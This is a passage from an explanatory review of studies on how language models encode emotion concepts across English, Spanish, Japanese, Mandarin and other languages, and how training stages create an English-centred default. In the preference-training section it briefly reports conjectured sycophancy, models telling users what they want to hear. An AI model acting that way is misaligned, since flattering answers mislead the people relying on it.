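| Frustrated and discouraged | 4 | 2 |
| Angry and discouraged | 5 | 5 |

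The similarity of the two models is the correlation between the two columns, here 0.14. If every Spanish distance were twice the English one, the correlation would be 1, because the overall scale of the distances doesn't affect it. In the study, the researchers used 271 emotions, correlated each emotion's distances to the others between the two models, and averaged the results.

| Similarity to English | Separate models | One multilingual model |
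|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 |

Havaldar and colleagues' conclusion that multilingual training anchors other languages' emotions to English and erases real differences assumes that the separate models for each language represented it well. If they did, emotions in Japanese and English would have almost nothing in common, which is hard to believe. Korean and English speakers agree far more than that. In *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation* (Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips, 2025), 369 Korean and 839 English speakers rated how similar pairs of emotions were, and the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.72.

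The comparison is rough because the measures and languages differ, but it suggests that much of the gap between the separate models came from differences in training data and quality. With another common distance measure, the similarity of the separate Spanish and Chinese models to the English one fell to −0.22, yet Spanish emotions are surely not arranged in the opposite way to English ones. The multilingual model may therefore have been closer to how people relate emotions, even if it also lost some real differences.

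Translation also removed some distinctions between emotions before the researchers measured anything. They started with 271 English words, which machine translation reduced to 247 different words in Spanish, 246 in Japanese and 210 in Chinese. Because the list started in English, it also left out emotions that have no English name.

They also placed "I am proud" and "I am ashamed" on Russell's circle in English and Japanese. They expected English pride to be more pleasant and more activated than Japanese pride, and English shame to be less pleasant than Japanese shame. Both differences in pleasantness appeared but were slight, and English pride was not more activated. They called the result inconclusive.

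### Evidence for a shared structure

Later studies of larger models found a good deal of common structure across languages. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared English and Chinese in the open models Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. The study used *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of features. An autoencoder may have 16,000 or more features, but only a few are active at a time, and ideally each has a single recognisable meaning.

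For each of 26 emotions, the researchers collected up to ten closely related words in each language and noted which features they activated. In one version of Gemma, this produced an English "emotion space" of 8,249 features and a Chinese one of 7,947. They then tested whether the features could predict people's ratings of how pleasant and how arousing 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words were.

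Features in both spaces predicted the ratings about as well as the full set did, while features in neither did significantly worse. Predictors trained on English also worked for Chinese and vice versa, though less accurately than within one language. However, each space contains about half of Gemma's 16,000 features, so two random selections of that size would share about 4,000. Many of the shared features may therefore have little to do with emotion in particular. The lower accuracy across languages could reflect cultural differences or differences in how Chinese and English raters used the scales.

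Wu and colleagues also steered the models toward six emotions, such as fear and joy, as they wrote sentences about 400 neutral words. A separate program detected more of the intended emotion as the steering got stronger. But they made the steering features separately for each language, so the experiment doesn't show that a fear feature made from English text can steer a model writing in Chinese.

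Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, tested transfer between languages. They showed a model five labelled texts at a time and recorded the average activity of 20 of its components. They then added this pattern to the model's internal numbers while it labelled new texts without examples. The texts came from the same collection as BRIGHTER. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

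| Language of the texts | No added pattern | Pattern from the same language | Pattern from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | – |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| German | 16.9 | 41.9 | 44.1 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 43.5 | 44.2 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 74.5 | 72.1 |

A pattern from English texts helped about as much as one from the language being tested, so at least part of how the model labels emotions works across languages. The shared part may be mostly an instruction to give emotion labels. When the researchers mixed irrelevant labels such as colours and nations into the prompt, the Chinese score was 0 without a pattern and 42.7 with one. The pattern evidently led the model to answer with emotion labels, but it could have done so without containing any information about which events make Chinese speakers angry.

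In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) looked for directions shared across a wider range of texts. They compared neutral sentences with versions rewritten to express various emotions, and found the main directions in which a model's internal numbers changed. They then checked whether texts written by people followed the same directions. These texts included English tweets and headlines, German plays from the 18th and 19th centuries, Hindi short stories, French texts for children, and Spanish and Italian social media posts.

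The directions matched closely. For the base version of Llama 3.1, the average similarity was 0.84 both in English and in the other languages, where 1 means identical directions. The most important direction resembled valence. Distances between emotions were less stable, and about half of the layers in one version of OLMo 2 distorted them severely. Probes identified the labelled emotion in only 39% to 47% of cases, which is above chance.

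Reichman and colleagues also trained a small module to shift the model's internal numbers so that it would name a chosen emotion. In languages other than English, the module raised the share of Llama's answers naming that emotion from 8% to 84%. This shows how strongly the internal numbers can influence the answer, but the researchers had trained the module to produce this effect.

### "Frustrated" in English, French and Spanish

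Ries and colleagues at Columbia University searched for local differences within such a shared structure. They examined Qwen3-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B in English, Spanish, French and Mandarin, using personal stories from sites such as Reddit and YouTube. In each story, the writer names a feeling, as in "I feel uplifted". For each language, they took the 200 most common emotion terms and up to 20 stories per term, then averaged each model's internal representations of a term over its stories.

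This avoids two weaknesses of the 2023 study. The terms come from people writing about themselves rather than from a translated English list, and all four languages share the same model.

Ries and colleagues first compared the models with the networks that Jackson and colleagues had built from words expressing more than one concept. To do this, they matched the models' terms to the 24 concepts in those networks, so that "annoyed" and "furious" both counted as anger. If a model matches a language family's network, terms whose concepts share a cluster should be closer together in the model than other terms.

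In all three models, English, French and Spanish fitted the Indo-European network better, relative to the Sino-Tibetan one, than Mandarin did. When the researchers shuffled the cluster labels many times, chance produced such a result about 1% of the time for Qwen3 and Gemma (p = 0.011 for each) and 3% of the time for Ministral (p = 0.031).

That is reasonable evidence that the models encode differences between these languages. But the test is relative, so it doesn't show that Mandarin in the models closely resembles the Sino-Tibetan network, or even that it fits that network better than the Indo-European one. Mandarin is also the only non-European language in the test.

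The neighbours of "frustrated" are easier to interpret. The table lists the five closest terms in a layer near the middle of each model, translated into English, closest first.

| Model | English *frustrated* | French *frustré* | Spanish *frustrado* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | annoyed, irritated, upset, angry, furious | offended, irritated, disappointed, helpless, furious | discouraged, desperate, distressed, annoyed, disappointed |
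| Ministral | annoyed, irritated, disappointed, angry, upset | offended, furious, disappointed, depressed, irritated | distressed, discouraged, annoyed, desperate, disappointed |
| Gemma | annoyed, irritated, upset, disappointed, angry | irritated, depressed, offended, disgusted, furious | distressed, discouraged, desperate, overwhelmed, annoyed |

The Spanish lists show the contrast that Soriano and Ogarkova found among people. "Annoyed" is the only anger-related word in any of the three, whereas "angry" appears in every English list. Ries and colleagues think that French fits the same pattern, but the evidence is mixed. The French lists include "depressed" and "helpless", but in all three models they also include "irritated" and "furious", so French seems to fall between Spanish and English.

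The evidence about pride is weaker. Earlier research found that Western speakers usually think of pride more positively than Asian speakers do, and Ries and colleagues write that the Mandarin word's closest neighbours include negative ones in every model. In Qwen3, however, the neighbours of 自豪 (*zìháo*, "proud") are 骄傲 (*jiāo'ào*), which can mean "proud" or "arrogant", and the words for "gratified", "honored", "glad" and "satisfied". In Ministral, "ashamed" is a neighbour in both Mandarin and English. Only Gemma shows a clear contrast, with "ashamed" and "guilty" among the Mandarin neighbours and only pleasant words among the English ones.

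The researchers also combined all 800 terms into one network per model. At first the words clustered mainly by language. Only 13% to 27% of translation pairs shared a cluster in the models' middle layers, though this was above the 5% to 10% expected by chance. The researchers then removed the part of any two words' similarity that was due only to their languages. After this correction, 61% to 81% of the pairs shared a cluster, compared with 16% to 21% expected by chance.

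In Qwen3, one of these multilingual clusters contains "angry", "frustrated", "sad" and their Spanish and French counterparts, so the contrast seen in the lists of neighbours is not visible in the broad clusters.

### What the probes recovered

Ries and colleagues then trained probes to predict people's ratings of each emotion term for pleasantness and activation. An ordinary accuracy score can make a property seem easy to read when the probe has just had enough examples to memorise it, so they used a measure based on *minimum description length*, which also accounts for how many examples the probe needs.

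Compression measures how much a probe shortens the message needed to send valence ratings from one person to another when both have the model's internal numbers. The sender transmits the first few ratings in full, and both people train the same probe on them. For the next batch, the sender transmits only corrections to the probe's predictions. They then retrain the probe and repeat the process until all the ratings have been sent. If valence is easy to read from the internal numbers, the predictions soon become good and the whole message is short.

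Valence compressed better than arousal in every model. Mandarin valence was about as easy to recover as French and Spanish valence in Qwen3 and Gemma, but harder to recover in Ministral, which was probably trained on less Mandarin text.

The researchers also tested whose ratings fitted the models best. They had each model translate the Spanish, French and Mandarin terms into English and gave each term the average English rating of its translations. A new probe then had to predict these English ratings from the original passages. The researchers compared the results using this formula:

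recovered = (C_translated − C_own) / (C_English − C_own)

C_own is the compression for a language's own ratings, C_translated for the ratings taken from English, and C_English for English terms with English ratings. If the three values for Spanish were 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, using English ratings would have recovered half of the gap between Spanish and English. A negative result would mean that the language's own ratings were easier to read than the English ones.

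For French and Spanish, valence was easier to recover with ratings taken from English. Ries and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models encode an English-centred view of how pleasant emotions are. The French result can't support this interpretation. The French ratings come from a 91-language collection that, as Havaldar and colleagues point out, relies on translated English ratings, so they don't strictly reflect native speakers' judgments. They also hardly vary from word to word, with a standard deviation of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for the English ratings.

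The Spanish ratings do come from native speakers, so that result is more informative. But they cover only 80% of the Spanish terms, compared with 98.5% for English. Averaging over several translations could also have made the borrowed ratings less noisy and easier to predict. And because each model did its own translating, a term it misinterpreted would have received a rating that matched the misinterpretation.

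The English ratings had no such advantage in Mandarin. They fitted about as well as the Mandarin ratings in Ministral, worse in Gemma's early and middle layers, and generally worse in Qwen3. Qwen3's extensive Mandarin training may have taught it how Mandarin speakers judge these emotions, but poor matches between Mandarin and English words could also explain the worse fit.

### English as an intermediate language

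If models convert other languages into English before working on them, English emotional meanings would probably influence their answers in every language. The best-known evidence on whether they do comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). They studied Llama 2, whose training text was almost 90% English, using a technique called the *logit lens*. It applies the model's final step, which turns internal numbers into word probabilities, to earlier layers to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

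When Llama 2 translated French *fleur* into Chinese, the logit lens decoded nothing sensible from the first half of the layers. The English word "flower" then appeared, and the Chinese 花 replaced it only near the end. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model's middle layers work with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English first.

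*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) extended this to whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in the two least English-centred models, words such as "the" and "and" usually didn't. For Mandarin, an English equivalent appeared for 71% of the words written by Gemma 2 27B but only 41% of those written by Aya 23, which was trained on 23 languages. Steering a model toward a topic also worked best with directions taken from English, even when the model was writing in another language.

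However, the logit lens may exaggerate the role of English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared it with a method that matches a model's internal numbers to the language whose typical numbers they most resemble. The second method detected less English in the same layers of the same models. The two methods often identified different dominant languages, and no one knows the true answer to check them against.

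The results therefore depend on both the model and the method. English was a strong competitor in Llama 2, a weaker one in Aya and the weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Bayazit and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions hardly increased the role of English, though they had expected it to.

None of these experiments used emotional situations. A word that surfaces in English may also keep some of its local meaning. The Spanish neighbours of *frustrado* came from the middle of the models, where English would be expected to have the most influence, but they still differed from the English ones. At least in those three models, any processing through English doesn't completely erase the local meaning. An English intermediate step may still help explain why English prompts often work better, but these findings don't show that it is the main reason.

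### Korean and English speakers compared with two chatbots

Kwon and colleagues also gave their similarity task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which rated every pair of 57 emotions ten times, in English and in Korean. The ratings are model outputs, so they are indirect evidence about internal representations, but they can be compared with people's ratings, and most of the internal studies lack such a comparison. The table shows how closely the models' average ratings correlated with people's.

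| Model and prompt language | English speakers | Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5, English | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, Korean | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5, Korean | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The English speakers' and Koreans' ratings correlate at 0.72, so a program that reproduced the English speakers' ratings exactly would score 0.72 against the Koreans'. Both models score at that level with English prompts and slightly above it with Korean prompts, so they seem to contain some information specific to Korean and to use a little of it when prompted in Korean. Their ratings are still much closer to those of English speakers.

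Some of that difference may come from the Korean ratings. Korean participants rated pairs such as boredom and horror, or envy and relaxedness, as moderately similar, which might reflect a real difference in meaning but could also come from careless answers. Random answers would lower the models' correlation with the Korean ratings however accurate the models were. Comparing one half of the Korean sample with the other would show how high a correlation the models could reach.

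The choice of concepts also favoured English. The researchers selected the 57 emotions in English first, and 25 translators then agreed on the Korean word only about two thirds of the time. The comparison did not include Korean emotions that have no English name.

### How one structure can hold local differences

Studies that find universal structure and studies that find cultural differences mostly measure different things. Studies of overall structure compare hundreds or thousands of distances between emotions at once, and most of those distances depend on whether the emotions are pleasant or unpleasant. Languages agree about which emotions are pleasant far more than about finer distinctions, as Jackson and colleagues found in the world's vocabularies.

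The invented distances for "frustrated", "angry" and "discouraged" correlated at only 0.14 because two of them were swapped between English and Spanish. Adding "happy" to both languages, at a distance of 10 from each of the other words, raises the correlation to 0.94, even though frustration is still closer to anger in English and to discouragement in Spanish. Two languages can therefore be very similar overall and still differ in the local distances that matter most for interpreting a quarrel.

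For the same reason, the 0.72 figure for Korean and English speakers doesn't show that a model needs to learn only a few exceptions. Someone comforting a frustrated person needs to know whether they want to complain or give up. Both feelings are unpleasant, so a model could represent valence perfectly and still choose the wrong one.

### From word meanings to interpretations

A model that places *frustrado* correctly may still not predict when Spanish speakers feel frustrated. The networks and probes concern what emotion words mean, while an affective norm links a situation to a feeling. For example, a model could have learned that Japanese 恥ずかしさ covers embarrassment, shame and shyness, and still fail to predict that feeling when relatives greet one another with kisses.

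There is also evidence that models with similar representations of emotion can behave differently. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared how 12 small models arrange 21 emotions. Excluding one immature model family, the arrangements correlated at 0.74 to 0.92 between families. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 correlated at 0.81, although they were near opposite extremes on a test of how readily models give way to users and follow procedures. That test did not concern emotion or culture.

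Jeong also found that the results depend heavily on the method of measurement. For Mistral 7B, the arrangement of emotions extracted from passages the model was given was almost unrelated to the arrangement extracted from passages it wrote itself, with a correlation of 0.09. Two studies of the same model may therefore differ only because of how the researchers extracted the numbers.

Researchers could use CEDAR's Japanese stories to test directly whether models encode information that they don't use in their answers. They could train a probe on some of the stories to predict the emotion Japanese speakers chose, then apply it to other stories that the model had answered wrongly. If the probe correctly predicted "embarrassment" where the model had answered "happiness", the model would have encoded the relevant information without using it in its answer. Researchers could then steer the model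 along the probe's direction to see whether strengthening that information corrects the answer without making the model answer "embarrassment" for every story.

### Mostly languages with plenty of text

Nearly all of this research covers high-resource languages, such as English, Spanish, French, German, Mandarin and Japanese. Hindi, the main exception, had the weakest results in the study by Reichman and colleagues. Steering in Hindi still raised the share of answers naming the chosen emotion by about 50 percentage points, but it was unreliable for subtler emotions such as envy. The researchers claim universality only for languages and styles reasonably well represented in a model's training text.

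Internal representations also seem to differ more from the English ones in languages with less training text. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that in one 32-billion-parameter model, the representations for high-resource languages were consistently more similar to the English ones than those for other languages were. In Amharic or Emakhuwa, where models often have trouble understanding the text at all, a greater distance from English could mean that the model has preserved a local view of emotion, or just as easily that it has hardly learned what the words mean. Researchers would need native speakers' ratings of emotion words in those languages to tell the two apart.

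## Where the default comes from and how it can be changed

A model could learn to predict too little embarrassment in Japanese at any stage of its training. The first stage, pretraining on plain text, produces a *base model*. Developers then train the model further on sample answers, many of them translated from English, and on people's judgements. The best way to find out what a stage does is to compare the model before and after it, but the comparisons below concern facts and values far more often than emotions.

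### Pretraining text

Some of the leaning toward English is already present in base models. Ries and colleagues compared "frustrated" with *frustrado* in base versions of the three models, so pretraining alone produced both the contrast between the two words and the better fit of English pleasantness ratings to Spanish terms.

English made up almost 90% of Llama 2's training text, and training on such unbalanced text does little to teach a model local differences in emotion. Suppose that praise usually leads to pride in English text and to indebtedness in Japanese text, and that Japanese makes up 1% of the training text. A model that predicts pride in both languages makes this error only in the Japanese text, so correcting it hardly improves the model's predictions overall.

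Who writes about a culture also matters. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and found that models answered them better in the local language than in English. The advantage shrank for everyday matters that locals take for granted. The researchers attribute this to locals seldom mentioning such things, while foreigners ask about and describe them. Consistent with this explanation, the Chinese model Qwen2.5-72B did very well on Chinese social norms and on specific things such as Chinese foods, but trailed GPT-4o on everyday Chinese common sense.

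Norms about emotion probably go unstated, like other common sense. A Japanese writer has little reason to explain that a kiss on the cheek from an aunt would be embarrassing. A visitor might explain it, but visitors write mostly about what surprised them, so a model that relies on their accounts could learn an exaggerated contrast between cultures.

More text in a language may not be enough, either. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu used 58,086 Arab and Western examples to study why models working in Arabic prefer Western foods, places and the like to Arab ones. They looked for causes in the pretraining text and in differences between Arabic and English.

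### Balanced training and the Aya models

In 2023, Havaldar and colleagues proposed two remedies: better models for single languages, and multilingual models trained on a more balanced mix of text. The Aya models, which Cohere built for many languages, are the closest thing to a test of the second remedy. Dai and colleagues write that the performance of these models on CEDAR varies less between languages than that of other models, and that this confirms the value of optimising for many languages.

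The variances they compare cover different sets of languages, because the two Aya-Vision models have no scores in Swahili, the language in which many other models did worst. It is fairer to leave out Swahili for every model, as the next table does for the stories, using the individual scores. A lower standard deviation means more even results across the other six languages.

| Model | Average score (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
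|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B | 39.5 | 3.5 |
| Pixtral-12B | 34.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.9 | 4.6 |
| Aya-101 | 31.6 | 4.6 |
| Aya-Vision-32B | 44.1 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.4 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.8 | 7.7 |

The claim holds for Aya-Vision-8B, which has the most even scores of the 16 models with results in these six languages. It got 38% of the Japanese stories right, ten points more than Qwen3-VL-8B, which is the same size, and slightly more than Gemini. Aya-Vision-32B's scores are less even than GPT-4o's. Aya-101's scores are even but low, ranging from 25% in Spanish to 38% in Hindi.

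Similar scores across languages don't show that a model adapts to each culture, since a model that got only 30% right in every language would have them too. Aya-Vision-8B also answered "surprise" far too often for pictures in Arabic, though not in other languages. The models in the table differ in much more than their mix of languages, so a proper test would be to train two otherwise identical models on different mixes and evaluate both on CEDAR.

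### Giving a sentence and its translation the same embedding

Developers often want a model to treat a sentence and its translation alike, so that what it learns in English carries over to other languages. This is called cross-lingual alignment. In one common form, a new model S learns to copy the embeddings of an existing English model T. For an English sentence s and its translation t, training reduces

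loss = ‖T(s) − S(s)‖² + ‖T(s) − S(t)‖²

The first term is the squared distance between the two models' embeddings of the English sentence. The second is the squared distance between the old model's embedding of the English sentence and the new model's embedding of the translation. The loss reaches zero only if the new model gives the translation the same embedding that the old model gave the English sentence.

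If *frustrado* has the same position as "frustrated", *enfadado* the same as "angry" and *desanimado* the same as "discouraged", the distances between the Spanish words match the English ones. Frustration is then closer to anger than to discouragement in Spanish too, even if Spanish speakers understand it differently. The formula counts that difference as error, which training reduces. In practice the error never reaches zero, so some of the difference may remain.

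Havaldar and colleagues call this explicit alignment. They also describe implicit alignment, which arises because models learn from sources such as Wikipedia, where articles in different languages cover the same topics. To measure explicit alignment, they compared how a multilingual model and an aligned version arrange 271 emotions. The two arrangements correlated at 0.48 in English, 0.33 in Japanese, 0.28 in Spanish and 0.10 in Chinese.

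Alignment therefore changed the other languages more than English. But it changed English a good deal too, probably because the aligned model had also learned to match paraphrases. The theory predicts that the Spanish and Chinese emotions would move toward the English ones, and the correlations don't show that they did.

A better-controlled experiment used a modern model, though it tested everyday knowledge rather than emotion. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, started from the base version of Gemma 3 12B and tried four ways of aligning it:

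- They trained it on 6,000 English questions and answers, machine-translated into six languages.
- They did the same and also pulled together the internal numbers for a sentence and its translation in a middle layer.
- They trained it on the translated answers and rewarded it for replying in the language of the question.
- They left the model untrained and pushed its internal numbers toward English while it answered.

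They then asked questions in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. Some had the same answer everywhere, such as what percentage of the body is water, while others had answers that varied by country, such as the number to call in an emergency. The researchers deleted phrases such as "in Greece" so that only the language indicated the country.

All four methods improved the answers to the universal questions on average, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but made the answers to the local questions worse. Rewarding replies in the language of the question lowered accuracy on local questions the most, by 3.4 points, and training on the translated answers alone lowered it the least. Both methods used the same translated answers, so the content of those answers can't account for the whole loss. About 40% of the local questions included an answer from the United States or Britain, and the three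 trained models chose it more often as training went on.

Emotions may be more vulnerable than emergency numbers because the differences are harder to see. Greece and the United States obviously have different numbers, but "frustrated" and *frustrado* look like the same word in any set of translations. Researchers could test this directly on Han and colleagues' models by measuring whether *frustrado* moves closer to anger at each step of the training.

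### Labels carried over by translation

Translation can also introduce English norms through labelled data. Havaldar and colleagues criticise a collection of social media posts in 19 languages whose creators used machine translation to transfer emotion labels between languages. A model trained on labels transferred from English learns English speakers' judgements, which then count as correct on a test built the same way.

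Nobody has shown how much this contributes to the default in chatbots, whose training includes far more text than any emotion dataset. The straightforward remedy is to have native speakers label the texts and then train a model on their labels. Of the possible remedies, researchers have tested this one most directly on emotion. After such training, the small model AfroXLMR-Social did much better on Amharic posts than GPT-4.1 mini.

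Chen and colleagues' 2026 work on art comes closer to training for cultural differences, because different groups of viewers labelled the same collection. Open models trained on part of the collection predicted the Chinese-speaking viewers' emotions much better than commercial models without such training.

These large gains suggest that a shortage of suitable examples explains much of the models' difficulty. But some of the gain must come from learning how the viewers tend to use the nine available labels. A model that has learned how Chinese speakers describe a painting of the moon may be no better at interpreting how they feel after a quarrel.

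### Fine-tuning on survey answers

An early attempt to change a model's cultural outlook used opinions instead of emotions. For *CultureLLM* (2024), Li, Sitaram and colleagues took 50 questions, such as whether men make better political leaders than women, from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. To get more training examples, they had GPT-4 reword each question and a program swap in synonyms, which produced about 500 variants that kept the original answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, or trained it further, on these examples, making one version for each of nine cultures for about six dollars each.

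Across about 60 test sets, the new versions beat the original GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average. The tests covered tasks such as detecting hate speech, offensive language and spam, but none covered interpreting emotion. Knowing someone's view of male politicians seems unlikely to help a model recognise spam, so some of the gain may come from practice in answering short classification questions.

The rewording was also careless with emotion words. For a survey item about wanting to make one's parents proud, Li and colleagues' examples of equivalent versions include "The hope to bring vanity to my parents". A filter that compared the embeddings of the old and new sentences was supposed to catch changes in meaning. If this sentence passed, the filter failed to separate pride from vanity, and a model trained on the result would learn to confuse the two.

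*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) re-examined the approach and found that survey answers alone did little to adapt a model to a culture's values, weakened its results on other tasks, and caused it to lose some factual knowledge. Adding descriptions of what people consider acceptable in particular situations distinguished the cultures more clearly and preserved more of that knowledge. This is encouraging for emotion, because emotional norms also concern particular situations. A person's general opinion about family or religion doesn't show how they would feel about a guest who keeps his shoes on.

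### Preference training and warm answers

In the last stage of training, people or programs compare a model's replies, and the model learns to favour the kind they prefer. One widely used method, direct preference optimisation, reduces

loss = −log σ(β × (g_preferred − g_rejected))

Here g is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become since this stage began, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Culture enters the formula only through the choice of preferred answer. If raters like warm replies, the model becomes warmer, and the formula does not limit that warmth to the model's own manners or to one country.

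Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest this may be why models rate friendly feelings so highly when they play white Americans. They connect it with *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Another explanation they suggest is that Americans may value traits such as being a good friend without expressing the corresponding emotions very strongly, and that models may confuse the two.

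Both ideas are conjectures, since the study included no base models. Giving the same questionnaire to the base and final versions of an open model would test the first, although base models follow instructions poorly. The first idea also doesn't easily explain why most models chose anger too often on CEDAR, unless training for warmth taught them to respond warmly while predicting anger in other people.

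*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) states in its review of earlier research that cultural preferences "crystallize" during fine-tuning. That fits the growing preference for American and British answers in Han and colleagues' experiment. But Ries and colleagues found a leaning toward English in base models, so the later stages of training may strengthen a tendency that began in pretraining.

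### Preferences from native speakers

If raters' preferences shape a model, it should answer differently when trained on different raters' preferences. Guo and colleagues tested this with the CARE questions. They had native speakers score nine models' answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted the culture, then trained four small models to prefer the highest-rated answer to the lowest-rated. To find norms that people rarely write down, they had students living abroad search social media for accounts of culture shock and turn them into questions.

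The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after training, on 150 new questions per culture, each in the local language.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

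Every average rose, and this small set of native judgements worked better than general preference data with 3 to 17 times as many examples. Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start out stronger benefit more. Mistral's results support this, but Llama's don't, because Llama began almost as low as Mistral in Chinese and still gained more than any other model in all three languages.

All four models gained least in Japanese, and only two of the 12 gains exceeded 0.55 points. Adding questions about foreign cultures to the training also raised scores on local culture, from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic, perhaps because a model learns what is particular to a place from examples of what people do elsewhere.

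CARE has no category for emotion. The closest is social norms, where Gemma's score rose from 6.33 to 6.93 in Arabic but only from 5.67 to 5.80 in Japanese. The judgements also came from only two main raters for Chinese, two for Arabic and five for Japanese. Additional raters agreed closely with them on a sample of 75 questions, but raters might agree less about feelings, since readers often differ about the feelings in a text.

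### Missing, entangled or suppressed knowledge

More training is unnecessary if a model already has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it. Two studies of models' internal numbers, again using cultural facts, reach different conclusions about whether models have such unused knowledge.

Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, argue that models represent less documented countries through better documented ones. They asked three small models questions such as where Greeks like to spend their holidays. They then took the internal numbers behind each answer, inserted them into a second prompt that asked for cultural knowledge, and recorded what the model wrote. This gave them a list of cultural items for each country. After removing items that appeared for every country, they calculated, in simplified notation,

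F(A → B) = the weighted share of A's items that also appear in B's list

If the score from Ethiopia to the United States were high and the score in the other direction were low, Yu and colleagues would take this as a sign that the model represents Ethiopia partly in American terms. They found such one-way links from other countries to Iran and the United States.

The formula may produce such links by itself. Suppose a model lists 10 items for Ethiopia and 100 for the United States, all with equal weight, and six appear in both lists. The score from Ethiopia to the United States is 0.6 and the reverse score is 0.06, only because the American list is longer. A purely Western bias also does not easily explain the prominence of Iran.

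The models' answers showed little of this bias. In a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 picked the wrong answer from a country with a high-resource language 19% of the time and each of the other two wrong answers 18% of the time. Internally, though, the models gave more weight to the high-resource options when they made mistakes. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on countries with low-resource languages mostly to missing knowledge. Fixing them would therefore mean adding information about those countries rather than removing a bias.

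*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) examined knowledge of mythology in 18 open models and concluded that the failure occurs later in the process, with models suppressing correct information they hold internally when they produce an answer. The paper notes that a single model could have both problems. Yu and colleagues' own results partly support the suppression account. When they put the items they had extracted back into the prompt, Llama's accuracy on everyday questions rose from 48% to 55%, so it had not been using all the information it held. On a second dataset, however, the same procedure lowered its accuracy from 71% to 65%.

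### Steering a finished model

Users can bring out suppressed knowledge without retraining the model, most simply by naming the country in the prompt. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that this brought recent GPT models closer to local values for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. Naming the country changes predictions of emotion much less.

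Han and colleagues tried to use steering to reproduce the effect of naming a country in a question. They gave the model questions with and without phrases such as "in Greece", averaged the difference in its activations, and added that average to its activations while it answered questions that named no country. For the model trained on translated answers, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 48.1% on local questions and fell by 0.1 percentage points on universal ones.

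Steering worked better at layer 28 of the model's 48 than at layer 20, where pushing toward English helped most with universal questions. Combining the two, each at its own layer, improved both kinds of answer. It also made the trained models choose American and British answers less often, by up to four points, but they never returned to the base model's level. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment permanently destroyed some cultural nuance, but the result shows only that this kind of steering couldn't recover it.

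Two other studies suggest where to intervene. Yamamoto et al. (2026), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, identified individual model units that support cultural knowledge. Switching them off lowered scores on cultural tests by up to 30% but barely affected scores on general language tests. Zou, Jiao and Hu, in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, object that single units often mix cultural knowledge with particular words, and instead isolated features that respond to a culture however the question is phrased.

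None of these experiments steered a model toward a culture's emotions. Han and colleagues' method may not work for this, because naming a country changes little about how a model handles emotions, and a direction obtained that way can contain only those changes. A direction taken from situations in which Japanese and English speakers reported different feelings would be more likely to work.

### Stereotypes and losses elsewhere

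Most of these remedies teach a model one answer per culture. Li and colleagues averaged the survey answers of Jordan and Iraq and used the result as the Arabic opinion. Guo and colleagues rewarded the single answer that raters liked best. Such training can bring a model's typical answer closer to a group's, but it can also make the model even less able to represent members who differ. Models' ratings of emotions already vary much less than people's. Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming a country in the prompt has a similar drawback.

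Training that improves one ability can also weaken another. Fine-tuning on surveys made models lose some factual knowledge, and Yamamoto et al. found that training on general language tasks weakened cultural understanding when it changed the parts of the model that contain many culture-related units. Developers could leave those parts unchanged during such training, which would take much less work than repairing the damage later.

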